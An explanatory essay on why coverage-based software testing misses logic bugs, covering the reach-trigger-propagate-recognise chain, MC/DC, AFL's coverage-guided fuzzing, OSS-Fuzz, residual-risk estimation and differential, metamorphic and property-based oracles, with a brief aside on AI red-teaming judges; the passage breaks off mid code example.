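# Why coverage-based testing misses bugs that semantic reasoning catches, and whether AI evaluation has the same blind spots

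## What has to happen for a test to reveal a bug

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it behaves as its makers intended. Most large projects automatically run thousands of small tests after every change, and some tools generate new inputs around the clock. Testing can find mistakes, but it cannot show that none remain, because there are far too many inputs to try. *Introduction to Software Testing*, a set of university lecture slides (Johnson-Matthews, 2024), gives the example of a function that averages three whole numbers, which has roughly 80 octillion possible inputs on a 32-bit machine. Tests can even run a faulty line millions of times without revealing the mistake, as happened in the video software FFmpeg.

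### Faults, failures and oracles

The word "bug" blurs the distinction between a fault and a failure, which matters in testing. *Faults, Errors, Failures* (Praphamontripong, 2026) defines a fault as a defect in the program's text, which exists whether or not anyone runs the program. Running the faulty code may put the program into a wrong internal state, meaning that a value in memory or the result of a comparison differs from what it should be. A failure is output or behaviour that differs from what the makers intended. In Praphamontripong's example, a function should count the zeros in a list but mistakenly starts at the second item. Given the list 4, 6, 0, it starts from the wrong position but still returns the right answer, 1. Given 0, 4, 6, it returns 0 instead of 1, which is a failure.

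A failure helps a tester only if something identifies it as a failure. The test oracle is whatever decides whether the program's behaviour in a test is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. An oracle can be a person reading the output, or an assertion, which is a line in a test that states the expected result and fails the test if the program returns anything else. It can also just check for crashes.

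Barr and colleagues compare any oracle D with an ideal oracle G that always gives the right verdict. D is sound if it accepts only acceptable behaviour: D(a) ⇒ G(a) for any behaviour a. It is complete if it accepts all acceptable behaviour: G(a) ⇒ D(a). An unsound oracle passes some bad behaviour (a missed failure), and an incomplete one flags some good behaviour (a false alarm). At one extreme, crash detection raises few false alarms, because crashes are rarely acceptable, but it misses every failure that leaves the program running.

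A good deal of automated testing still relies on crash detection. Fuzzing is the practice of running a program on many generated inputs and watching for signs of failure, usually crashes. Because nobody has to supply the expected results, a fuzzer can work through millions of inputs unattended. Programmers often add a sanitizer, which is instrumentation that makes a program stop and report when it breaks a general rule, such as the rule against reading memory it hasn't been allocated. Without the sanitizer, the program might read that memory and keep running. These general rules apply to nearly every program. A logic bug breaks the intended rules of one particular program, as when an online shop applies the same discount twice, and it does so without a crash or other general warning sign.

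Coverage is the usual measure of how much of a program a set of tests has run. Line coverage is the share of lines that ran, and branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occurred. Tests reach 100% branch coverage only if every yes-or-no decision has gone both ways.

### From fault to failing test

Four things have to happen before a test reveals a fault. The test must *reach* the fault, so that the faulty code runs. It must *trigger* the fault, so that the program's internal state goes wrong. The wrong state must *propagate* to the outcome. Finally, something must *recognise* that the outcome is wrong. If any of these doesn't happen, the test passes.

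*Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) traces the idea to the doctoral dissertations of Morell and Offutt. In *PIE*, Voas (1992) built a measuring technique on it, named after propagation, infection and execution, the first three steps in reverse order. The three-step model ended at the program's output and left out whether anyone would notice that the output was wrong. Ammann and Offutt's textbook and Li and Offutt (2017), in *Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing*, added that step. The result is now called the RIPR model, for reachability, infection, propagation and revealability.

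The addition matters because a test seldom examines everything a program produces. Li and Offutt compared ten new ways of checking results with two baselines. Checking only for runtime exceptions was not effective at revealing failures, but checking part of the program's state revealed nearly as many failures as checking all of it.

The steps form a chain of probabilities:

P(revealed) = P(reached) × P(triggered, if reached) × P(propagated, if triggered) × P(recognised, if propagated)

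Voas's technique, which Voas and Miller describe in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, estimates the first three factors by experiment. For each place in a program, the tool counts how often random inputs run it. The tool then alters the code there and counts how often the state afterwards is different. Finally, it restores the original code, overwrites a variable with a random value just after that place, and counts how often the output changes. In their illustrations, 345 of 1,000 executions of an altered line produced a different state, and 3 of 10 overwritten values affected the output. If both figures applied to the same line, a fault there would change the output in only about one execution in ten (0.345 × 0.3), but the line would count as covered whether or not the output changed.

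### A faulty withdrawal check

Suppose a bank's specification says that a customer may withdraw any amount that is at most the balance and at most a set limit. A programmer writes:

```
def may_withdraw(balance, amount, limit):
    return amount < balance and amount <= limit
```

The fault is one missing character. The first comparison should be `<=`, and as written the function will not let a customer with exactly 100 in the account take out 100. Three inputs get different distances along the chain:

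| Balance, amount, limit | Intended answer | Actual answer | How far the fault gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 50, 200 | allow | allow | reached |
| 100, 100, 50 | refuse | refuse | reached, triggered |
| 100, 100, 200 | allow | refuse | reached, triggered, propagated |

With (100, 50, 200), the faulty comparison and the correct one give the same result, because 50 is both less than 100 and at most 100. The faulty line runs without producing a wrong result, so even a perfect oracle could not detect the fault.

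With (100, 100, 50), the comparison is false when it should be true, which puts the program in a wrong state. The limit masks the fault, because the amount exceeds it and the program should refuse anyway.

With (100, 100, 200), nothing masks the fault, and the function refuses a withdrawal that it should allow. A fuzzer watching for crashes would miss this because the function returns normally. A sanitizer would miss it too, because a wrong refusal breaks no rule about memory. An assertion that expects approval would catch it. Whether general checks like crash detection and sanitizers catch a fault depends on which rule it breaks, not on the kind of mistake the programmer made. For example, an off-by-one error in a C check that guards a memory access may let the program read past the end of an array, which a sanitizer would catch.

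This fault occurs only when amount equals balance. A tool that drew both uniformly at random from the 32-bit integers would produce such a pair about once in 4.3 billion tries. A tester who has only (100, 50, 200) therefore needs a different input, whatever oracle they use. A tester who already has (100, 100, 200) but checks only for crashes needs a different oracle, and changing the input won't help.

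Voas and Miller argue that faults are easier to miss in testing when a function has many more possible inputs than possible outputs, which would explain why masking is common in functions like this one. The withdrawal check takes three numbers and returns a single yes or no, so many different internal states produce the same answer. They advise designers to let such a module return more of its internal state, even though this goes against the usual preference for hiding it. If the withdrawal function gave a reason with each refusal, (100, 100, 50) would return "insufficient balance" where the right reason is "over the limit", and a test using that input, which now misses the fault, could catch it.

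### How much of the chain coverage measures

The function's body is a single line, so each of the three inputs alone gives 100% line coverage. Line coverage cannot distinguish the input that exposes the fault from the two that don't.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a stricter measure that the aviation standard DO-178C requires for airborne software at its highest assurance level, can also miss this fault. The inputs (100, 50, 200), (100, 150, 200) and (100, 50, 20) satisfy MC/DC because they make each comparison both true and false, and each comparison changes the final result while the other stays true. But the function returns the correct result for all three inputs, because amount never equals balance.

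Test suites in real projects have the same gap as this toy example. Schuler and Zeller (2013) describe a parser class covered by a single test that checks no results, so the suite doesn't show whether the parser works. They proposed "checked coverage", which counts a statement only if its result feeds into an assertion. For their opening example, *Silent Success* (2026) reports that 83% of statements are covered and 0% are checked. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018) calls a method "pseudo-tested" if the tests run it but check none of its effects, so a programmer could delete its body and every test would still pass.

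*Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. The study used eleven open-source Java projects and their developers' own tests. For each branch outcome the tests covered, it forced the decision to go the other way and reran the relevant tests. For 5,999 of the 32,944 covered outcomes (18%), the reversal visibly changed the path the program took, but no test failed. Even among methods whose tests covered every outcome, a third contained at least one such reversal. In one method of a command-line library, the tests covered all eight outcomes but would have missed the reversal of seven, because they checked only that the resulting text existed and began with a certain prefix.

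This method is a form of mutation testing, in which researchers plant small artificial faults and check whether the tests detect them. Rahman and colleagues also examined all 12,822 planted faults that a standard mutation tool would report as reached but undetected. In 53% of them, the decision came out the same as before on every input, so the fault was never triggered. In the other 47%, the decision did change, but every test still passed. A coverage report counts the code as exercised in both cases.

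Weak oracles do not explain the whole 47%. Rahman and colleagues examined 22 of the triggered but unnoticed outcomes by hand. Eleven gave the same result on the inputs in use, just as the limit hides the fault in the withdrawal check, so detecting them required a new input. Another eight, such as one involving a switch that controls logging, had no effect on any result that mattered. Only two produced a visible difference that the tests failed to check, and the last was an artefact of the measurement. The sample is small, and the researchers drew it evenly across projects, so it does not give reliable proportions.

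Other work suggests that missing checks play a larger role. Du, Palepu and Jones (2024) found in *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants* that adding assertions to existing tests, with no new inputs, could catch up to 84% of the planted faults those tests had missed. They counted any stable difference in memory that a test could have checked, whether or not it would be relevant to a specification.

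Where the chain breaks also depends on the kind of fault. In *Ripples of a Mutation*, Du and colleagues followed more than 43,000 planted faults through 1.1 million test runs in ten Java projects. Every run in the analysis reached its fault. Three types of fault show how differently things can go from there:

| Planted fault | Runs that went into a wrong state | Runs in which the test failed |
|---|---|---|
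| Boundary shifted, such as `>` changed to `>=` | 29% | 26% |
| Condition negated, such as `==` changed to `!=` | 80% | 59% |
| Call to a method that returns nothing deleted | 59% | 14% |

The withdrawal fault is a boundary fault. Such faults are hard to trigger, but once the state goes wrong, the tests usually fail. Deleted calls, by contrast, put most runs into a wrong state, which usually lasts to the end of the test. About three-quarters of the tests in which it lasts that long still pass, because nobody wrote an assertion about what the missing call was supposed to do. Du and colleagues compared program states only when the altered method finished, so they would count a masked comparison like the one in (100, 100, 50) as never triggered. Some of the 71% of boundary runs that look untouched may therefore have gone wrong briefly and recovered. The faults were also planted, and human mistakes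 may behave differently.

People disagree about which part of this chain to work on to find more bugs. Some want to run more code on more inputs, since no check can catch a fault that the tests never trigger. Others want better oracles, to catch failures that already occur in tests but go unnoticed. A newer approach is semantic reasoning, which means working out from code, comments and documents what a program should do and looking for places where it does something else. A careful reader could find the fault in the withdrawal function this way without running anything. A similar dispute is possible about tests of AI models. Developers deliberately search for inputs that make a model behave badly, which is called red-teaming, and they often use a second language model to judge whether an output is acceptable. They can miss a bad behaviour because no prompt brought it out or because the judge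 passed it, and how often each happens is an open question.

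## The case for measuring and increasing coverage

The first reason to run more code is that tests cannot reveal a fault they never reach, however good the oracle. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues write in *Reachable Coverage* (2023), "A fuzzer cannot find bugs in code that is unreachable." A coverage report lists the lines that no test has run, so a programmer can see where the tests provide no evidence.

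Coverage is also easy to measure, and measuring it doesn't require anyone to judge what the program should do. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014), in *Coverage and Its Discontents*, point out that many development environments include tools for line and branch coverage, and that these work even when every test passes. Programmers most need them then, because the program could be sound or the tests could be weak. Counting the faults that the tests detect would be a better measure, but it requires a list of the program's faults, which is what the tests are meant to help find. Groce and colleagues, who are not enthusiastic about coverage, give the usual view among testers as "coverage is necessary but not sufficient to expose bugs". People who favour coverage rely on the claim that it is necessary.

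### A stricter measure for aircraft software

Tests can achieve full branch coverage without exercising much of a complicated decision. Suppose a system should act when `a and (b or c)` is true. Two tests are enough for branch coverage, one that makes the expression true and one that makes it false. If `c` is false in both, a programmer could delete `c` and both tests would still pass.

MC/DC, the measure required for the most critical airborne software, closes this gap. In its strictest form, each condition needs a pair of tests in which that condition changes, the others stay the same, and the result of the decision changes too. Four tests do this here:

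| Test | a | b | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in `a`, tests 1 and 3 only in `b`, and tests 3 and 4 only in `c`. If someone deleted `c`, test 4 would fail. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Ten conditions might therefore need only 11 tests instead of 1,024.

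Aviation engineers write their tests from the requirements, so each test comes with an expected result. They use MC/DC to find code that the tests have not exercised properly. In 2014, Groce and colleagues noted that no widely used development environment could measure MC/DC. The compilers GCC and Clang both added support for measuring it in 2024.

### How a fuzzer uses coverage to search

Coverage can also guide a search for new inputs. AFL++'s *Technical Details* describes the method of American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), the fuzzer on which AFL++ is based:

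1. The user supplies one or more seed inputs, such as a small valid image for a program that reads images. These form the queue.
2. AFL takes an input from the queue and mutates it. It begins with simple changes, like flipping each bit in turn or adding small numbers. Later it makes several random changes at once and splices inputs together.
3. It runs the program on the mutated input and records which parts of the code ran.
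4. If the run covered something new, AFL adds the input to the queue. Otherwise it throws the input away, unless the program crashed.
5. It goes back to step 2 and repeats this until someone stops it.

AFL measures coverage in edges. A block is a stretch of code that runs from start to finish without branching, and an edge is a move from one block to another. Edges carry more information than blocks. A run through blocks A, B, C, D, E and a run through A, B, D, C, E visit the same blocks, but only the second goes from B to D.

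When AFL prepares a program for fuzzing, it gives each block a random number. It also inserts a little code that does this whenever a block runs:

```
index = current XOR (previous >> 1)
map[index] = map[index] + 1
```

XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 wherever they differ, and `>> 1` shifts the digits one place to the right. Suppose block A has the number 1100 and block B has 1010. Going from A to B adds one to map entry 1100 (1010 XOR 0110), and going from B to A adds one to map entry 1001 (1100 XOR 0101). Without the shift, both moves would add to entry 0110, and AFL couldn't distinguish them.

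The map therefore records how many times each edge ran. AFL groups these hit counts into eight buckets (1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more) and treats a new bucket for an edge as new coverage. It keeps an input that is the first to make an edge run twice, but it ignores a change from 47 loop iterations to 48.

Nested comparisons show why this feedback helps so much. Some common sound and video files begin with the letters RIFF, and a program might check for them one at a time:

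```
if data[0] == 'R':
    if data[1] == 'I':
        if data[2] == 'F':
            if data[3] == 'F':
                read_header(data)
```

Suppose `read_header` contains a fault. A blind fuzzer that fills the four positions with random bytes gets all of them right about once in 256⁴ (4.3 billion) tries. A guided fuzzer can find the letters one by one. Say its seed has no correct letters and each attempt sets one of the four bytes to a random value. The fuzzer needs about 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts to find the R. That input takes a new edge, so the fuzzer keeps it and builds on it. If it divides its attempts evenly among the inputs in the queue, it needs about 2,048 more for the I, 3,072 for the first F and 4,096 for the second. The total is about 10,240 attempts, roughly 400,000 times fewer than with blind guessing.

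AFL's documentation reports a test on a real program, GNU patch, which applies lists of changes to text files. The fuzzer started from a dummy text file and used different rules for deciding which inputs to keep:

| Rule for keeping inputs | Edges reached | Highest-coverage input produced |
|---|---|---|
| None (blind fuzzing, similar number of runs) | 265 | first four bytes of a list of changes |
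| New blocks | 1,130 | almost valid list |
| New edges | 2,070 | list with one group of changes |
| New edges or hit-count buckets | 2,597 | list with four groups of changes |

Counting edges favors a fuzzer that searches for edges. The last column is better evidence, since the guided fuzzer built a working file format from a seed that contained none of it. In a similar experiment that began with a valid list of changes, the last rule led to one crash and the others led to none.

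### What OSS-Fuzz has found

OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that fuzzes important open-source projects every day, has used this method on a large scale. Five months after the launch, Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) reported that the service was running 10 trillion test inputs a day, covered 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs. By May 2025 it had helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project page. Kato, Shirai and colleagues note in *Raise or Check?* (2026) that it was fuzzing 1,320 projects in August 2025.

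Most of these reports are easy to confirm, because the fuzzer supplies an input that makes the program fail. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), Google's announcement of automatic patches for OSS-Fuzz bugs, describes a "near-zero false positive rate". But Google noted in a 2017 post that not every project treats running out of time or memory as a bug. The same post mentions an arithmetic error in the encryption library OpenSSL, so fuzzing can also find logic bugs, as long as something checks the answer.

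Reaching more code has also uncovered old faults. Google has used language models to write fuzz drivers, the small programs that feed a fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the new drivers covered 370,000 more lines in 272 projects and exposed a memory error in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. Google said the existing human-written drivers could not have found it. But Google also noted that a function can have full line coverage and still contain bugs, so some of the benefit may have come from running already-covered lines under new conditions.

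*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) examines about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions across 878 OSS-Fuzz projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects and the second in 20%. The share was below 5% by the 26th session and then stayed around 2%. Coverage rose in 52% of the sessions that found a bug and in 21% of the others. This fits the idea that new coverage exposes bugs, but code changes could explain part of the difference, since coverage also fell more often in the sessions that found bugs.

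Much of the steady yield in later sessions probably comes from new code. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs, 77% of which came from recent code changes. It also cites two very different estimates of how quickly OSS-Fuzz finds bugs. In one, the median bug took five days to detect. In the other, the median time from introduction to fix was 324 days, of which only about two came after detection. The studies used different sets of bugs, and the estimates may depend heavily on how researchers date a bug's introduction.

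Coverage can help testers decide where to spend more effort. Kato and colleagues trained a model to predict the days on which a project would introduce a vulnerability. The most useful signal was the share of newly changed lines that fuzzing had covered. In a simulation, their best strategy needed about 92 extra fuzzing sessions per vulnerability found, compared with 172 for a simple rule that ignored the predictions. Coverage reports can also show that a fuzzer is falling behind. For example, the encryption library mbedtls kept growing while the number of lines the fuzzer ran barely changed.

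### Why each new bug costs more

More computing power helps much less with finding new bugs than with finding the same bugs again. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran the guided fuzzers AFL and libFuzzer on almost 300 programs for more than four years of processor time. To calculate what more machines would have achieved, they compressed the timeline, so that an hour on one machine became half an hour on two.

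Doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs. On one benchmark, 512 machines would take less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But finding more bugs in the same amount of time requires exponentially more machines. If one extra bug requires twice as many machines, two extra bugs require four times as many, and ten require about a thousand times as many.

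Böhme and Falk explain this with a simple model. If a random input has probability pᵢ of triggering bug i, the expected number of different bugs after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

A bug is likely to turn up once n is around 1/pᵢ. Suppose one input in a million triggers the first bug, one in ten million the second, one in a hundred million the third, and so on. Each bug then takes ten times as many inputs to find as the one before. Real bugs are not spaced so neatly, but the curve looks similar whenever their probabilities span many orders of magnitude.

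The calculation assumes that machines share their discoveries without overhead, so it underestimates how many machines are needed. It also assumes that the fuzzer and the program stay the same. A new fuzz driver or a better seed can turn a one-in-a-trillion bug into a one-in-a-million bug, which may be much more effective than adding a million times more machines. Shirai and colleagues (2025) cite research in which 62% of the obstacles to coverage growth were attributed to the design of the fuzz driver.

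### Estimating what is left to find

When a fuzzer has run for weeks without a crash, its user has to decide whether to stop. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

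Let n be the number of inputs run so far, and f₁ the number of paths that exactly one of those inputs took. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is

f₁ / n

To see why, suppose we pick one of the n inputs at random. The chance that no other input took its path is f₁/n, because f₁ of the inputs were alone on their paths. The next input is compared with n inputs instead of n − 1, so its chance of taking a new path is about f₁/n too.

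Böhme tried this with AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images:

| Time | Inputs run (n) | Paths seen once (f₁) | f₁/n | Expected inputs per new path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 0.0000070 | 142,000 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.00000076 | 1.3 million |

The expected wait for a new path rose from about a minute and a half to 15 minutes, but AFL's normal display made it look as if the wait had fallen. At 12 hours, the display showed that the last new path had appeared 18 minutes earlier. At 24 hours, it showed that the last one had appeared only 31 seconds earlier.

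A related formula estimates the number of paths still to find as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of paths that exactly two inputs took. At 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths and f₂ was 70, which gives an estimate of about 1,400 more. This was too high. After a week AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408.

AFL found no crash during that week. Böhme counted a crashing path as a new kind of path, so the next input can't be more likely to cause a new crash than to reveal a new kind of path. After 24 hours, that puts the chance of a new crash at no more than about one in 1.3 million.

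Later work found errors in both directions. The estimate can be too high when researchers count lines or blocks instead of whole paths, because one input may reach hundreds of new blocks together. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the hundredth run enters a long, unexplored part of a program. The number of blocks seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so f₁/n becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the *inputs* that reached at least one such block, which gives three inputs and an estimate of 0.03. On eight real programs, their method's typical error was a fifth as large.

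The estimate can also be too low, because a guided fuzzer improves as it runs. Each input it keeps makes some others easier to find, but the formula assumes the odds of finding each input stay fixed. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, warn that someone who trusts the simple estimate may stop far too early, since reaching the intended level of risk could take orders of magnitude longer.

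Even a perfect estimate would cover only failures that the oracle can detect. In the libjpeg-turbo run, a sanitizer checked for memory errors, so the figures could have been the same if the library had decoded every photograph in the wrong colours. The estimate also applies to the fuzzer's inputs, which may be nothing like those of real users. The fault in the withdrawal check is a tiny risk by this measure because random numbers almost never trigger it, but customers often empty their accounts.

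### What the search throws away

AFL selects inputs by the edges they take and their hit counts, and ignores most of the program's internal state. In the withdrawal check, a request for 99 from a balance of 100 takes the same edges as a request for 50. The request for 99 is closer to exposing the fault, but AFL discards it if it already has the request for 50, so it can't reach 100 step by step as it reached RIFF. Even a request for exactly 100 takes the same edges as one that exceeds the balance, so if AFL already has one of those, it discards the request for 100 too unless something checks the answer.

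Edge coverage can miss the order of events in the same way. Suppose a program reads commands in a loop, returning to the top after each one. If earlier inputs have already opened, read and closed files, an input that closes a file and then tries to read it may add no new edge, even though it leaves the program in a state that no earlier input produced. AFL then discards the input unless it puts some edge's hit count in a new bucket. After discarding it, AFL has to find the whole sequence again if the failure needs one more command.

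AFL can even miss new edges, because its standard map has only about 65,000 entries and two edges sometimes share one. The documentation lists collision rates of 7% of edges for a program with 10,000 branches and 30% for one with 50,000. If an earlier input has already filled the shared entry, a new edge "may go completely unnoticed", according to AFL++'s guide *MapDensity.md*.

Finer coverage measures recover some of the information that AFL loses. *AFL N-Gram Branch Coverage* describes an option that records the last several branches together, which reveals some differences in order. LibFuzzer can also track the values in comparisons and keep inputs that bring the two sides closer, which would help with the withdrawal check. But a fuzzer that keeps more inputs has less time for each. The number of possible paths through a program grows very quickly with its size, and AFL discards inputs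 that add no new edges or hit-count buckets to keep its queue manageable.

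## The case for better test oracles

If a program wrongly refuses a withdrawal of exactly 100 from an account holding 100, a fuzzer that tries this input will report nothing, because the refusal doesn't crash the program. People who want better oracles see this as the main weakness of automated testing. Tools can generate trillions of inputs, but most check the results only for crashes and similar signs of trouble. Logic bugs "rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect", according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). Barr and colleagues saw a similar imbalance in research. By the time of their survey, researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating inputs, but none of those advances helped check what the program did with them.

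### Programs whose right answer nobody knows

In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker questioned the assumption that a tester can always tell whether an output is correct. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if finding the right answer some other way is too hard in practice. Many programs, such as climate simulations, are non-testable because people wrote them to find answers they didn't have. Others produce so much output that nobody can check it all. Weyuker also warned that testers sometimes feel sure that a wrong answer is correct.

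Weyuker's paper discusses several partial solutions. A tester can use simple inputs with known answers, although the program may fail only on complicated ones. A tester can also reject an implausible result, such as a probability of 1.3, without knowing the true value. Or someone can independently write a second program, which Weyuker called a pseudo-oracle, and compare the two programs' outputs.

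Researchers now call the difficulty of distinguishing right behaviour from wrong the oracle problem. Barr and colleagues sort the ways of dealing with it into four categories. The last column of this table gives the number of publications they found in each, out of 694 from 1978 to 2012:

| Oracle | Basis for the verdict | Example for the withdrawal check | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | a formal statement of the intended behaviour | the answer is yes exactly when amount ≤ balance and amount ≤ limit | 317 |
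| Derived | other material, such as documentation, an earlier version or other runs | last year's version gives the same answer | 245 |
| Implicit | things that almost no program should do | the function doesn't crash or hang | 76 |
| Human | a person's judgement | a bank employee reads the answer | 56 |

Implicit oracles take almost no effort to use and work on any program, but they detect only obvious failures. People can apply unwritten expectations, but they are slow. Someone who judged one result every ten seconds would need a full working day to check the tests AFL ran in two seconds on libjpeg-turbo. Specified oracles are fast and precise, but Barr and colleagues note that most testers in industry have no formal specification.

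That leaves derived oracles as the main hope for most software, though they usually can't provide a verdict for every test. Barr and colleagues allow for this by defining an oracle as a partial function, which may return a verdict for some tests but not others.

### What fuzz drivers check

OSS-Fuzz relies heavily on implicit oracles. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (Qian, Yang et al., 2026) inspected the source code of 1,068 of its fuzz drivers and found that 63.9% contain no checks of their own and rely entirely on crashes. About half of the others check only that the input is valid or that the driver itself is working. Only 18.9% of the drivers have a functional oracle, meaning a check on whether the library did its job.

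Two drivers for C-Blosc2, a data compression library, show the difference. One tests a checksum, a short number that programs calculate from a block of data to detect accidental changes. It calculates the checksum of the whole input at once, calculates it again piece by piece, and stops the program if the results differ, so nobody has to know the correct checksum. The other driver compresses some data and then frees the memory. If the compressor garbled the data, the test would still pass, because the driver never decompresses the result to compare it with the original.

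Qian and colleagues used language models to add checks like the one on the checksum. The models generated 3,475 rules from ten existing drivers and the projects' documentation, and 77.3% of the rules were applicable. The models then wrote 12,351 new drivers based on these rules, and 6,228 were valid. In three-hour runs, the valid drivers covered 18.7% more edges on average than the originals and triggered 1,528 unique crashes.

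This is weaker evidence for better oracles than the number of crashes suggests. A failed check stops the program just as a memory error does, so a crash could come from a bug in the library, a wrong rule or a mistake in the driver. All 6,228 drivers also descend from the same ten, so many crashes may share a cause. A driver that calls the library more often can also run code that the original never reached, and some crashes may come from that code. The old oracle would have detected those failures, so the new driver helped by reaching or triggering the fault.

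*AFL-ICP* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers clearer evidence from industrial control protocols, the rules by which machines in factories and power grids exchange messages. A device that wrongly changes state or silently drops a message keeps running, so an ordinary fuzzer does not detect the error. The paper's tool, also called AFL-ICP, uses language models to convert a protocol's official specification, which in one case is 1,444 pages long, into message formats, a diagram of the permitted order of messages, and notes on more complicated rules. The tool then fuzzes the device, records its responses, and uses a language model to compare them with the specification.

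AFL-ICP found 24 previously unknown vulnerabilities across four protocols, 16 of which were semantic or logic bugs. It also generated better inputs and reached more code than other fuzzers, so the oracle alone doesn't explain these results.

Coverage-guided fuzzers discard inputs that take an already covered path, even when the program's answer is wrong. A tester who checks only the saved inputs will miss these failures, even with a perfect oracle. The oracle has to check every execution, either as it runs or later from a complete set of recorded responses.

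### Differential testing

Differential testing runs the same input through two or more programs that should behave the same way and compares the results. It uses Weyuker's pseudo-oracle approach, usually with existing software. If a bank's old system allows the withdrawal (100, 100, 200) and the new one refuses it, either at least one system is wrong or the bank has changed its policy.

Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor, are good candidates because several exist for the same language. In 2011, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr described Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The tester compiles the program with several compilers, or with one compiler at different optimisation settings, and runs each compiled version. If the checksums differ, at least one of the translations is wrong.

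One of their examples is very short:

```
int foo(void) {
    signed char x = 1;
    unsigned char y = 255;
    return x > y;
}
```

A function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255 should return 0. A version of the GCC compiler that came with Ubuntu Linux translated one such function into code that returned 1. The compiler probably treated 255 as −1, because the same eight bits represent 255 as an unsigned number and −1 as a signed one. Neither the compiler nor the compiled program crashed.

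The hard part of building Csmith was avoiding false alarms. The C language doesn't define the result of some operations, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer, so two correct compilers can disagree about them. Csmith therefore generates only programs that avoid these operations. Yang and colleagues used it to report more than 325 previously unknown bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to the existing tests for GCC and Clang raised coverage by less than one percentage point, which suggests many of the bugs were in code those tests already ran.

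Differential testing can't detect a mistake that all the programs share. Shared mistakes are a risk even when people write the programs independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on 27 versions of one program, written separately by students at two universities. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their faults were unrelated. Compilers may be less prone to this, since Yang and colleagues never saw most of them agree on a wrong result.

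### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing needs only one program. It relies on a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the outputs for related inputs should compare. Suppose a program calculates sines. A tester may not know the sine of 1.234, but does know that sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x. The test has four steps:

1. Choose an input x and run the program on it.
2. Use the relation to construct a second input, π − x.
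3. Run the program on that as well.
4. Compare the two outputs, allowing for rounding. If they differ, at least one is wrong.

The withdrawal check has a useful relation too. Under the bank's rule, the amount must not exceed the balance or the limit, so swapping the balance and the limit should not change the answer. The faulty function refuses (100, 100, 200) but allows (200, 100, 100), which exposes the fault without anyone having to say which answer is right.

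Some true relations are less useful. Doubling all three numbers shouldn't change the answer either, but the faulty function also satisfies this relation, so a test based on it would never find the fault. The swap also misses some failures. With (100, 100, 100), the function wrongly rejects the input both before and after the swap, so the answers agree.

Le, Afshari and Su (2014) applied the idea to compilers in a method called equivalence modulo inputs. Consider this fragment:

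```
if (x > 10) {
    x = x - 1;
}
print(x * 2);
```

If x is 3, the subtraction doesn't run and the program prints 6. Deleting the subtraction therefore can't change the correct output for that input, although it would for an input of 20. The tester compiles both versions, runs them with x = 3, and checks that both print 6. This works as a test because the value of x isn't available at compile time, so the compiler has to translate the whole fragment, and removing even unused code can change how it optimises the rest.

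The method found 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, most of which made the compiler produce wrong code. It uses coverage data in an unusual way, to identify lines that did not run and that the tool can therefore safely delete, which makes the data part of the oracle.

SQLancer, a tool by Rigger and Su, tests databases with similar relations. One of them uses the fact that a condition in the query language SQL can be true, false or unknown. Suppose a table has three orders, with prices of 5, 12 and a missing value. Each order should match exactly one of these conditions:

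| Condition | Matching price |
|---|---|
| price > 10 | 12 |
| NOT (price > 10) | 5 |
| (price > 10) IS NULL | missing |

SQLancer runs all three queries and checks that together they return the whole table. If the database loses an order or returns one twice, the check fails. The check doesn't require knowing which orders should match a condition, so SQLancer can use complicated conditions that a person would struggle to evaluate. But the check still passes if the database puts the order for 12 in the second group instead of the first, because the three groups still add up to the whole table. In a 2020 paper, Rigger and Su reported that this method had found 175 bugs in widely used databases, including 77 logic bugs.

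### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, a programmer writes a rule that should hold for every input of a certain kind, and a tool generates inputs that might break it. The rule can be a metamorphic relation, a comparison with another program or a direct statement about the output. For the withdrawal check, it could be the swap:

```
@given(amounts, amounts, amounts)
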